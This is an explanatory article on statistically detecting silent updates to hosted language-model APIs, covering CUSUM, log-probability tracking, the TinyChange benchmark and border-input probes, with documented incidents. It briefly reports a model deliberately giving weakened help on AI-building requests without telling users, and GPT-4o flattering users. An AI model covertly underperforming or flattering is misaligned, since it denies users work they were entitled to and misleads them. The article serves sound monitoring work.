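# Detecting silent updates to a hosted language model with a fixed set of probe prompts

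## The monitoring task and its vocabulary

A hosted language model is a text-generating program that runs on its provider's servers, and users never hold a copy of it. They send a request naming the model they want to an internet address, called the endpoint, and the servers send text back. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others sell access this way, to programmers through an application programming interface (API) and to the public through apps such as ChatGPT. The provider can change what runs behind the endpoint at any time, and an unannounced change is called a silent update. An outsider can try to detect one by sending the same prompts at regular intervals and testing whether the answers have shifted, using mathematics developed in industrial quality control.

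A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It works out the next token with its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that it acquired in training. For each token i in its vocabulary the model computes a score z_i. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, appends it to the text and repeats. The temperature T is a setting that governs how random the draw is:

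P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly. The log probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability at T = 1, so a token with a probability of 0.7 has a log probability of about −0.36. Some endpoints return log probabilities for the most likely tokens along with the reply, but many return only text. Most products also put a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the provider, before the user's message.

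Users see their own prompt, the settings they chose, the reply and the name of the model. They do not see the weights, the serving software or the chips, and they see the provider's system prompt only if the provider publishes it. Nothing technical ties the model's name to one set of weights. Many providers offer "version-pinned" endpoints, whose names signal that the model will stay the same, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have no practical way to check. According to the paper, a provider might still switch to faster software or different hardware, patch the model against prompts that defeat its safeguards, serve a compressed copy that costs less to run, or use a lighter model at busy hours. An attacker or a rogue employee could also tamper with the model. Developers rely on consistency to keep their applications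 working, and researchers rely on it to reproduce their experiments. Regulators who assess a system only once assume that the company will keep serving it.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was an early attempt to measure drift by comparing versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. The versions were publicly identified as different, so the comparison showed how far successive releases can diverge, but not whether providers alter a model without changing its name.

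### Documented cases

Providers have since confirmed making silent changes, sometimes by accident. Three of the confirmed cases concern Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users on the social network X. In February 2025, users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) cites posts in which xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. Users could see the change because xAI left the prompt open to view.

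At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered Grok's prompt again. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The company also admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

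The July case began instead with an update to code upstream of Grok. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the update brought a set of discarded instructions back into use, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update stayed live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed does not appear anywhere in the history of its published system prompts. Publishing the prompts had exposed the February change, but by July the published prompt no longer matched the running one. A published prompt is therefore useful evidence about what a provider serves, but it cannot replace testing the endpoint.

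OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's weights. The rollout in ChatGPT began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI patched the system prompt late on Sunday, began restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timetable and acknowledges that the company did not proactively announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Anyone monitoring ChatGPT that week would have encountered three changes in under six days: new weights, a new system prompt, and the old weights again.

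OpenAI's evaluations before launch and its trial on a small number of users had generally looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI used those checks to decide whether the new version was good enough to release. A monitor only has to establish whether the answers differ from before, and a model's answers can change a lot while its benchmark scores hardly change.

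Anthropic's trouble in the late summer of 2025 came from the machinery around the model. In its incident report, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company dated one bug in Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a growing impact from 29 August, and a separate bug in Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic opened a public incident only in the first week of September, about four weeks after the earlier bug began. Its later technical account, summarised by InfoQ (2025), describes three overlapping faults:

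- An error in routing requests, connected with the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A misconfiguration of servers running on Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A compiler bug disturbed the routine that picks out the highest-scoring tokens, and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

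Anthropic has said that it never intentionally degrades its models, and nothing in the record of these bugs contradicts that. Whether the degradation was intentional hardly matters, though, to someone whose application stopped working properly in August.

Where the monitor sends its prompts also matters. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. From 4 March to 7 April, the tool ran by default at medium instead of high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic explained this change in a dialog inside the product, so it was not fully silent. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more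 than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt capped the length of replies, which lowered performance by 3% on one of the company's evaluations. Anthropic writes that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. None of the three changes affected the API, so even a monitor that queried it every hour would have correctly recorded no change, even though Claude Code had become worse.

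A model can hide behaviour from users without having been silently updated. From its launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened help with requests related to building highly capable AI, without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the system card, Anthropic's report on the model, which disclosed the practice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic walked back the limits within days. Monitoring compares current answers with a baseline, the answers collected before any suspected change, so it cannot detect a restriction that is already in the baseline.

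### Rounds, changepoints and alarms

A prompt that the monitor sends unchanged each time, with fixed settings, is a probe. The whole fixed set of probes is the battery, and p is their number. One pass through the battery is a round. It yields one number per probe, perhaps a log probability, perhaps a 1 for "yes" and a 0 for "no", so round t gives a vector with p coordinates:

X_t = (X_t,1, …, X_t,p)

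These vectors vary only by chance up to the changepoint, an unknown round ν that may never come. Some of this variation comes from drawing tokens at random, and some is serving noise, which is variation in the answers to the same request even though the model has not changed. After ν, at least one coordinate follows a different distribution.

A detector is a rule for deciding, after each round, whether to raise an alarm or wait, based on all the rounds so far. N is the round in which it raises the alarm. Two averages describe how good the rule is. The average run length is the expected value of N when the model never changes, which is the expected number of rounds until a false alarm. The detection delay is N − ν, the number of rounds between a change and the alarm, averaged over the cases in which no false alarm came first. A good detector has a long average run length and a short delay,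 but for any given battery, improving one worsens the other.

Take a battery of one probe, a question that the model answers "yes" 70% of the time before a change and 50% afterwards. A single "no" says little, since it was a common answer all along. Measured in standard deviations of one answer, the shift is 0.20/0.46, or about 0.44. Over 50 rounds, however, the expected number of "yes" answers falls from 35 to 25, and before the change that count has a standard deviation of only 3.2. Suppose the monitor counts the "yes" answers in successive batches of 50 rounds and raises an alarm whenever a count is too low. If the answers are independent, the binomial distribution gives the consequences of each choice of limit:

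| Alarm if "yes" answers in 50 are at most | Average run length, in rounds | The same, at one round an hour | Mean delay, in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 2,000 | 83 days | 60 |
| 26 | 8,900 | 1 year | 75 |
| 24 | 54,000 | 6 years | 113 |
| 22 | 430,000 | 49 years | 208 |

The delays assume that the change falls at the start of a batch. A change in mid-batch usually takes somewhat longer to detect. From the top row to the bottom, the average run length grows more than 200-fold and the delay only 3.5-fold, so false alarms can be made much rarer with a relatively small increase in delay. However, the delay cannot be reduced below a certain minimum. At one round an hour, none of the settings in the table would have detected the July change to Grok with a probe this weak, because the change lasted only 16 hours. Detecting it would have required more frequent rounds, more probes, or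 probes that the change affected more strongly.

Fixed batches waste some evidence because a change in mid-batch leaves answers from before and after it in the same count. The CUSUM, which goes back to E. S. Page's *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), avoids batches by keeping a running sum of evidence for a change and resetting it to zero whenever it turns negative. Each answer adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the change to its probability before. In the example, a "no" adds ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 and a "yes" adds ln(0.5/0.7) = −0.34. Before the change, the additions average −0.08 a round, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards they average +0.09, and the sum climbs until it crosses a threshold and triggers the alarm. Once the threshold is reasonably high, raising it by 1 adds about 11 rounds to the delay and multiplies the average run length by about e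 (2.7), so the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the required average run length.

These figures assume that the change affects every request. Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of requests in its worst hour. If each request in the example had a 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, the share of "yes" answers would drop from 70% to 66.8% instead of 50%. The number of rounds needed for a given level of confidence is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so the monitor would need about 39 times as many rounds.

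### Why an hourly significance test fails

Running an ordinary significance test every hour produces too many false alarms. If the monitor compares the newest answers with the baseline and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below 0.05, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 24 independent tests a day, the chance of at least one false alarm on the first day is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. The average run length is 1/0.05, or 20 rounds, which is less than a day, and the expected number of false alarms over a year of 8,760 hours is 438.

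A stricter limit makes false alarms less frequent but doesn't eliminate them. At 0.001, one occurs every six weeks on average. For any fixed level α above zero, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − α)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. Tests that share data, such as comparisons of the last 24 hours with the 24 before, are not independent. Their false alarms cluster in time but still recur for as long as testing continues.

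Pooling all the answers since the start and retesting as more arrive does not help either. The standardised difference between the pooled answers and their expected value fluctuates as data accumulate, and by the law of the iterated logarithm it will eventually exceed any fixed limit, even if the model never changes. An ordinary test's stated error rate holds only for a single test on a sample whose size was set in advance, whereas a monitor keeps testing indefinitely.

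False alarms increase with the number of probes and endpoints. A monitor that tests 100 probes separately at the 5% level will produce an average of five false alarms per round. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints hourly, and one such test per endpoint per hour would give about 227 false alarms a day. The usual remedy is to set a minimum average run length for the whole system, such as one year between false alarms, and then look for the detector with the shortest delay among those that meet it.

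## Recording token probabilities from a single prompt

A "yes" or "no" is weak evidence of the probabilities behind it. If the model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the log probability of "yes" falls from −0.36 to −0.69. On an endpoint that returns log probabilities, a monitor can measure that drop from a single reply, with serving noise as the only source of error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the shift is 0.34/0.05, or nearly 7 standard deviations. The shift is only 0.44 standard deviations when the monitor sees just the answer, so with log probabilities it needs less than 1/200 as many rounds for the same confidence.

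Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 log probabilities from a single API call to work out whether a model's scores were 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*). Converting scores to log probabilities shifts every score by the same constant, so they searched for a constant that would shift the returned values back to numbers a given format can represent.

### The test

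Log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues introduced, uses a single probe prompt, the letter "x". The monitor requests one output token and records the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. It repeats the request N times in each of two periods and tests whether the two sets of log probabilities differ.

Checking the replies for exact equality would not work, because serving noise makes them vary even when the model has not changed. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests also tend to run on different chips. Temperature does not add to this noise, since the log probabilities are for T = 1 whatever the setting.

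Each reply gives log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so a token near the bottom of the list may appear in one reply and be missing from the next. The monitor assigns a missing token the lowest log probability in the reply that omits it. The token's true value cannot be higher, or it would have made the list. The substitution therefore understates the fall when a token becomes far less likely and drops off the list.

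The monitor then averages each token's log probability over the N replies in each period. With a_i for the average of token i in the earlier period, b_i for its average in the later one, and n for the number of different tokens seen in either, the test statistic is the mean absolute difference:

S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here is an invented example with three tokens and four replies per period:

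| Token | Earlier log probabilities | Mean | Later log probabilities | Mean | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It | −0.60, −0.64, −0.58, −0.62 | −0.61 | −0.70, −0.66, −0.72, −0.68 | −0.69 | 0.08 |
| Hello | −1.50, −1.46, −1.52, −1.48 | −1.49 | −1.36, −1.40, −1.34, −1.38 | −1.37 | 0.12 |
| The | −2.10, −2.06, −2.14, −2.10 | −2.10 | −2.12, −2.08, −2.16, −2.12 | −2.12 | 0.02 |

S is (0.08 + 0.12 + 0.02)/3, or about 0.073. The probability of "It" has fallen only from 54% to 50%.

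To judge whether 0.073 is large, the monitor uses a permutation test. If the model has not changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, and other divisions of the eight replies into two groups of four should produce values of S about as large. There are 70 possible divisions, including the real one. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped reach 0.073, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The test moves whole replies between groups rather than single values, which preserves any tendency of the values in a reply to rise and fall together.

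With four replies per period, the smallest possible p-value is 0.029, which is far too large for a test that runs every hour. With ten per period, there are 184,756 ways to divide the replies, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001. The computer then tries B randomly chosen divisions, and the p-value is the share of them in which S is at least as large as the observed value. The test needs no formula for the noise, but it assumes that replies from an unchanged model are interchangeable, so noise that drifts over the day can make the p-value unreliable.

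### The TinyChange benchmark

To find out how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes a model whose weights are public and makes 58 altered versions of it, in four ways:

- Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on new examples, for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps (10 variants).
- LoRA fine-tuning, a cheaper technique that trains a small add-on to the weights, for the same numbers of steps (10 variants).
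- Pruning, which removes a fraction of the weights, from 1/1,024 up to all of them, choosing either the smallest weights or random ones (22 variants).
- Random noise added to every weight, with a standard deviation from 2^−15 up to 1 (16 variants).

Each fine-tuning step used one conversation from a public collection of real exchanges with GPT-4. The text resembles what the models already write, so the resulting change is realistic and hard to detect. The benchmark covered 290 variants of five models from the Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Llama and OLMo families, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion weights. To imitate serving noise, the researchers batched the probes with random user traffic.

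The study compared log-probability tracking with two methods that read only text. One gives the model 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra from the standard MMLU test and measures how much its accuracy on each question has changed. The other, Model Equality Testing, collects 50-token replies to 25 prompts and compares the two sets of replies position by position. Each test used ten replies per prompt from the original model and ten from the model under comparison. Each variant was tested against its original 1,000 times, and each original was also tested against itself 1,000 times.

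The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold for the test statistic. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen test of an altered model gives a higher statistic than a randomly chosen test of an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

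| Method | Area under the curve (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Text comparison | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the overall scores alone are weak evidence that log-probability tracking is more accurate than the quiz. The scores also average over models ranging from barely altered ones to ones with all their weights removed, which are easy to detect. The methods differ more clearly on small changes. Chauvin and colleagues counted an area of 0.9 as good detection. In the pruning experiments, the text comparison reached that level only when half the weights were removed, the quiz when 1/16 were removed, and log-probability tracking when 1/1,024 were removed, the smallest fraction in the benchmark. Log-probability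 tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on one conversation.

The letter "x" is unrelated to any of these changes. Among 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, scored only about one percentage point higher than the shortest. A single prompt can stand in for the others when a change affects nearly everything the model does, but real updates may or may not have such broad effects.

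In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on nine models of up to 9 billion weights, with a wider range of changes that included pruning about one weight in a million. Log-probability tracking again did very well on fine-tuned models and remained slightly ahead of their new method, which uses only text and relies on prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely.

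An area of 0.915 describes a single test, but an hourly monitor runs 8,760 tests a year and needs a strict limit to avoid frequent false alarms. If a single variant has this area, and its statistic follows a bell curve of the same width before and after the change, the two curves are 1.94 standard deviations apart. With a limit that allows one false alarm a year, each test then has only about a 4% chance of catching the change, and detection would take 25 tests on average if the tests were independent. A CUSUM would do better, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest it as a possible improvement to their procedure.

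The yearly costs assume one reply per prompt per hour, at the prices the researchers give for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which are $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At that rate, it would take ten hours after a change to collect ten replies from the altered model for a test. That would have left only about six hours of the 16-hour Grok incident of July 2025. Sending ten requests an hour removes most of the wait and costs about $1.40 a year, around 1% of the cost of the text comparison at one reply per prompt per hour.

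TinyChange does not test some common kinds of silent update. All its variants alter the weights, so the scores do not measure how well the method detects a new system prompt, although a prompt placed before the "x" could well shift the log probabilities. The simulated traffic reproduces the effect of batching on one kind of chip but not the variation between machines. The largest models in either study are much smaller than the flagship models that companies sell access to.

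### Why LoRA updates were harder to detect

All three methods struggled with LoRA, and it was the only type of change on which log-probability tracking had no clear lead. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W untouched and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W' = W + (α/r) B A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. TinyChange set both r and the scaling factor α to 8 and applied LoRA only to the matrices in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

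Chauvin and colleagues explain the difficulty by the size of the updates. For the smallest Qwen model, they measured the distance between the original weights and the altered ones, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

| Training steps | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^−5 | 4.3 × 10^−9 | 3,000 |
| 16 | 1.3 × 10^−4 | 9.5 × 10^−8 | 1,400 |
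| 256 | 3.5 × 10^−3 | 1.4 × 10^−5 | 250 |

It took 256 steps of LoRA to move the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

They explain the gap geometrically. An update matrix has singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, and its size is the square root of the sum of their squares. A rank-8 matrix has only eight nonzero singular values. If LoRA finds roughly the best rank-8 approximation to the full update, it keeps the eight largest singular values and loses the rest, so its update must be smaller than the full one.

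This is correct, but it accounts for only a small part of the gap. The eight largest of m singular values make up at least 8/m of the sum of squares, so cutting the rank to 8 can shrink an update by at most a factor of √(m/8). No weight matrix in this Qwen model has more than 896 singular values, so this factor is at most about 11. The attention matrices hold just under a tenth of the model's weights, so training only those would shrink the update by another factor of about 3 if ordinary fine-tuning spread its changes evenly. Together these factors give about 35, but the measured ratio after one step is 3,000.

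Much of the remainder probably comes from how LoRA training begins. B normally starts at zero, as in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026), so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. The first step can change only B, because A has no effect on the output while B is zero, and the product B A stays tiny until B grows. The ratios fall steeply as training goes on, which fits this explanation. The learning rate, which scales each step, also matters. TinyChange used 10^−6 for both kinds of fine-tuning, whereas *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* used 5 × 10^−4, 500 times as much, to adapt the older language model GPT-2. A provider that trained with a rate like that would move the weights much further at each step. The LoRA scores are therefore a guide to very small updates, and may well understate how easy it would be to detect an ordinary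 commercial LoRA update.

### Changes that the first token does not reveal

A change can alter the rest of a reply without affecting the first token. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider shortening answers at busy times by making the token that ends a reply more likely. They consider such cases rare, arguing that most realistic changes alter the model's weights and therefore affect the first token too. That is true of changes to the weights, but some of the faults on record did not involve the weights. For example, a monitor that sends one letter in a fresh session would never have triggered the Claude Code bug that affected idle sessions, even if it had queried the right product.

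Some providers also refuse requests for a single token. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. OpenAI's own API continued to accept single-token requests. At the prices above, 16 tokens an hour cost about $1.72 a year, so the minimum is inconvenient but affordable.

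### Which endpoints return log probabilities

The method's main limitation is that many endpoints do not return log probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities on request. Fireworks and Azure returned them for the top 5 tokens, xAI for the top 8 and the other providers for the top 20. The 164 included every available xAI model, several from OpenAI and many open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download).

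Since then, OpenAI and Google have withheld log probabilities from several of their newest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support them. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the user J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. J_Kvt was told that this was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them.

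Providers may withhold log probabilities partly for technical reasons. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and providers often hide it. The first visible token may then follow hundreds of hidden tokens that differ between requests, so its log probability varies far more than it would from serving noise alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could not see the first token at all on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because the reasoning was hidden. According to a user's post in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, none of the company's reasoning models had offered log probabilities since the first, o1-preview.

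Switching reasoning off sometimes restores log probabilities. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users obtained them from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 by setting the reasoning effort to "none". One user found that GPT-5.1 returned the top five, while GPT-5.2 and 5.4 gave a server error when asked for more than one. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 now returned 20 and that GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Among the newer models, OpenAI lets users turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. One request to each of the first three will show whether it then returns log probabilities, but a monitor should repeat the check regularly, since access to the GPT-5 models changed within days. Even a supported model can leave gaps in the record. A user in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* found the field intermittently empty in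 replies from the GPT-4.1 series.

Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold log probabilities. Researchers have used them to work out the internal dimensions of proprietary models and to extract one layer of their weights. This concern does not apply to open-weight models, whose weights are already public. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks providers to return log probabilities at least for open-weight models and any others well behind the frontier.

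## Probes for endpoints that return only text

When an endpoint returns only text, the monitor has to estimate token probabilities from repeated random replies. The number of replies it needs depends heavily on the prompt. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.1 relative to the only other likely token. If the token's probability was 70% before the update, it is now 72%, and the monitor needs about 4,000 replies for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the two tokens had exactly equal scores and the monitor had set the temperature to 0.01, the same update would raise the token's probability from 50% to more than 99.99%, and six replies would be enough.

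### Border inputs

Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, searches each endpoint for border inputs, their term for prompts on which two or more tokens tie for most likely. It then sends these prompts repeatedly at the lowest temperature the endpoint accepts.

The theory behind it treats an update as a small move of the weights, of length ε in some direction h. For replies of one token at temperature T, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is given by

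SNR² = (1/T²) hᵀ J_zᵀ Σ(p) J_z h

J_z is the matrix of derivatives of the token scores with respect to the weights, so J_z h lists how fast each token's score changes as the weights move. Call these rates d_i. Σ(p) is the covariance matrix of a single draw, with p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere. Multiplying out gives a simpler form:

SNR² = (1/T²) [Σ_i p_i d_i² − (Σ_i p_i d_i)²]

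The bracketed term is the variance of the d_i over the tokens the model might draw. It is zero if only one token can appear. It is also zero if the update moves the scores of all the likely tokens by the same amount, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores.

With n replies and a false-alarm rate of α, the best possible test misses a small change with a probability of about

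Φ(Q_α − √n · ε · SNR)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Q_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (1.645 for 5%). The number of replies needed is therefore proportional to 1/SNR².

When only two tokens matter, with probabilities q and 1 − q, the formula reduces to q(1 − q)δ²/T², where δ is the difference between their two rates. Lowering the temperature has two opposing effects. It increases 1/T², but if one token is ahead, it also drives q towards 1 and the product q(1 − q) towards zero. The table gives SNR² for δ = 1, first for an exact tie and then for two tokens whose scores differ by 0.1:

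| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 42 |
| 0.02 | 625 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 0.00008 |

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues proved a theorem about SNR as the temperature T falls to zero. If a single token has the highest score, SNR tends to zero, because q(1 − q) shrinks exponentially while 1/T² grows only as a power of 1/T. If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, SNR tends to infinity unless the update moves all the tied scores equally, which almost no direction h does. The result holds for any model weights, so a monitor can use it without knowing them.

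Two tokens can tie exactly only because computers round their scores. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.01 and 20.05 both become 20. At a temperature of exactly zero, the software normally picks the token with the highest score, so if the reply still varies, serving noise is probably changing which token is ahead. The noise then plays the role of temperature in the theorem, and the smaller it is, the smaller the update that will make one token always win. But the two tokens may not appear equally often.

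### Searching for ties and testing them

The monitor searches for probes by sending many very short prompts, mostly single tokens, three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then sends each of those prompts 50 times to establish a baseline.

If tied tokens appear equally often, sending each prompt three times usually finds border inputs with the fewest requests. When a fraction f of prompts are border inputs, two repeats take 4/f requests per border input found, and three take 4/f − 2/3. Four repeats take fewer requests than three only if f exceeds 75%. At f = 1%, two, three and four repeats take 400, 399 and 456 requests, so the choice between two and three hardly matters. Three repeats expose a 50:50 tie 75% of the time but a 90:10 tie only 27% of the time, so the search tends to select more even ties, which are also more sensitive probes.

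The basic test raises an alarm if any token appears in the baseline but not in the new replies, or the other way round. With n₁ baseline replies, n₂ new replies and k equally likely tokens, the probability of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

If the model has changed, so that k₁ tokens were possible before, k₂ are possible now and c are common to both, the probability of missing the change is at most

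(c/k₁)^n₁ × (c/k₂)^n₂

Suppose a probe has two equally likely output tokens, and 50 baseline replies are compared with three new ones. If an update leaves only one of the two tokens, the probability of missing the change is at most (1/2)^50, which is negligible. False alarms are the problem, because an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. This probability rises to 52% if the tokens are actually split 80:20. With three equally likely tokens, three replies fail to show all of them 78% of the time.

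More replies would lower the false-alarm rate, but slowly. Each additional reply halves it for a two-way tie, and a lower bound in the same paper shows that no other test can reduce it faster. To keep false alarms below one a year at one round an hour, a single border input would need 15 replies per round.

Spreading the 15 replies over five border inputs, three for each, makes the measurement more robust, but the monitor then needs a rule for combining the results. If it raised an alarm whenever any of the five inputs returned the same token in all three replies, 76% of rounds would produce a false alarm. With an unchanged model, at least four of the five inputs do so in 1.6% of rounds, and all five do so in 0.1%, or about once every 43 days.

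For their experiments, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing rule with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares. If the old replies were split evenly between two tokens, three new replies split 2:1 between those tokens give a distance of 0.17, three that all use one of them give 0.5, and three that use neither give 1. The test statistic is the average distance over the five prompts.

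### How well border inputs work

On TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models, five border inputs with three replies each had an area under the ROC curve of 0.9. Hourly rounds cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, scored 0.61 for the same money. It needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, and no other text-only method reached 0.9 at any cost tested. Border inputs also scored 0.87 on models after a single step of fine-tuning. For a fixed number of requests, using more prompts worked better than repeating each prompt more often. For example, five prompts sent ten times each outperformed one prompt sent 50 times.

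A new system prompt should also break ties, since it too changes the scores, but TinyChange does not include one.

The method works only on endpoints that have border inputs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of endpoints with 1,000 candidate prompts, and on 76% with 2,000. The share rose to 78% when they included endpoints that answer only after visible reasoning, treating the first word of the reasoning as the reply. They excluded endpoints whose input and output prices averaged more than $0.50 per million tokens, so these percentages apply more to cheap models than to flagships.

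An earlier search of 93 endpoints included some more expensive models. It found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint, but none for the same model on Amazon Bedrock in nearly 15,000 requests, and none for a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash in 15,000 requests. Raising the temperature above zero makes border inputs easier to find but less sensitive.

Border inputs rarely carry over to another model. The odds that a prompt was a border input for one model were only 1.07 times as high if it was a border input for a different model. Even between two providers serving the same model, the odds ratio was just 2.4. So after a real update, most prompts in the battery will produce the same token every time, and by the theorem, such prompts are almost useless for detecting the next update. The monitor must search for new border inputs before it can resume. It should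 also keep the old prompts, because a provider may restore the earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, and the old ties would return.

### Comparing whole replies

An alternative is to let the model write a sentence or two and compare the distribution of replies before and after. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel k(y, y′), a function that scores how similar two replies are. Writing "old" and "new" for replies from the two periods,

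MMD = E k(old, old′) + E k(new, new′) − 2 E k(old, new)

where E denotes an average over pairs of replies to the same prompt. The researchers had most success with a kernel that simply counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose that two old replies of 50 tokens agree at 12 positions on average, that two new ones also agree at 12, and that an old and a new one agree at 11. The MMD, before scaling, is 12 + 12 − 22 = 2. For an unchanged model it would be zero apart from chance. A permutation test, like the one for log probabilities, converts the result into a p-value.

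This kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position. The test is therefore efficient with few replies, but it misses changes that don't affect those frequencies, and a trivial formatting change can register as a very large difference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the Hugging Face inference service dropped the space at the start of each reply from a Mistral model. This shifted every character by one position, and the MMD test reported a difference in 100% of trials. When they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

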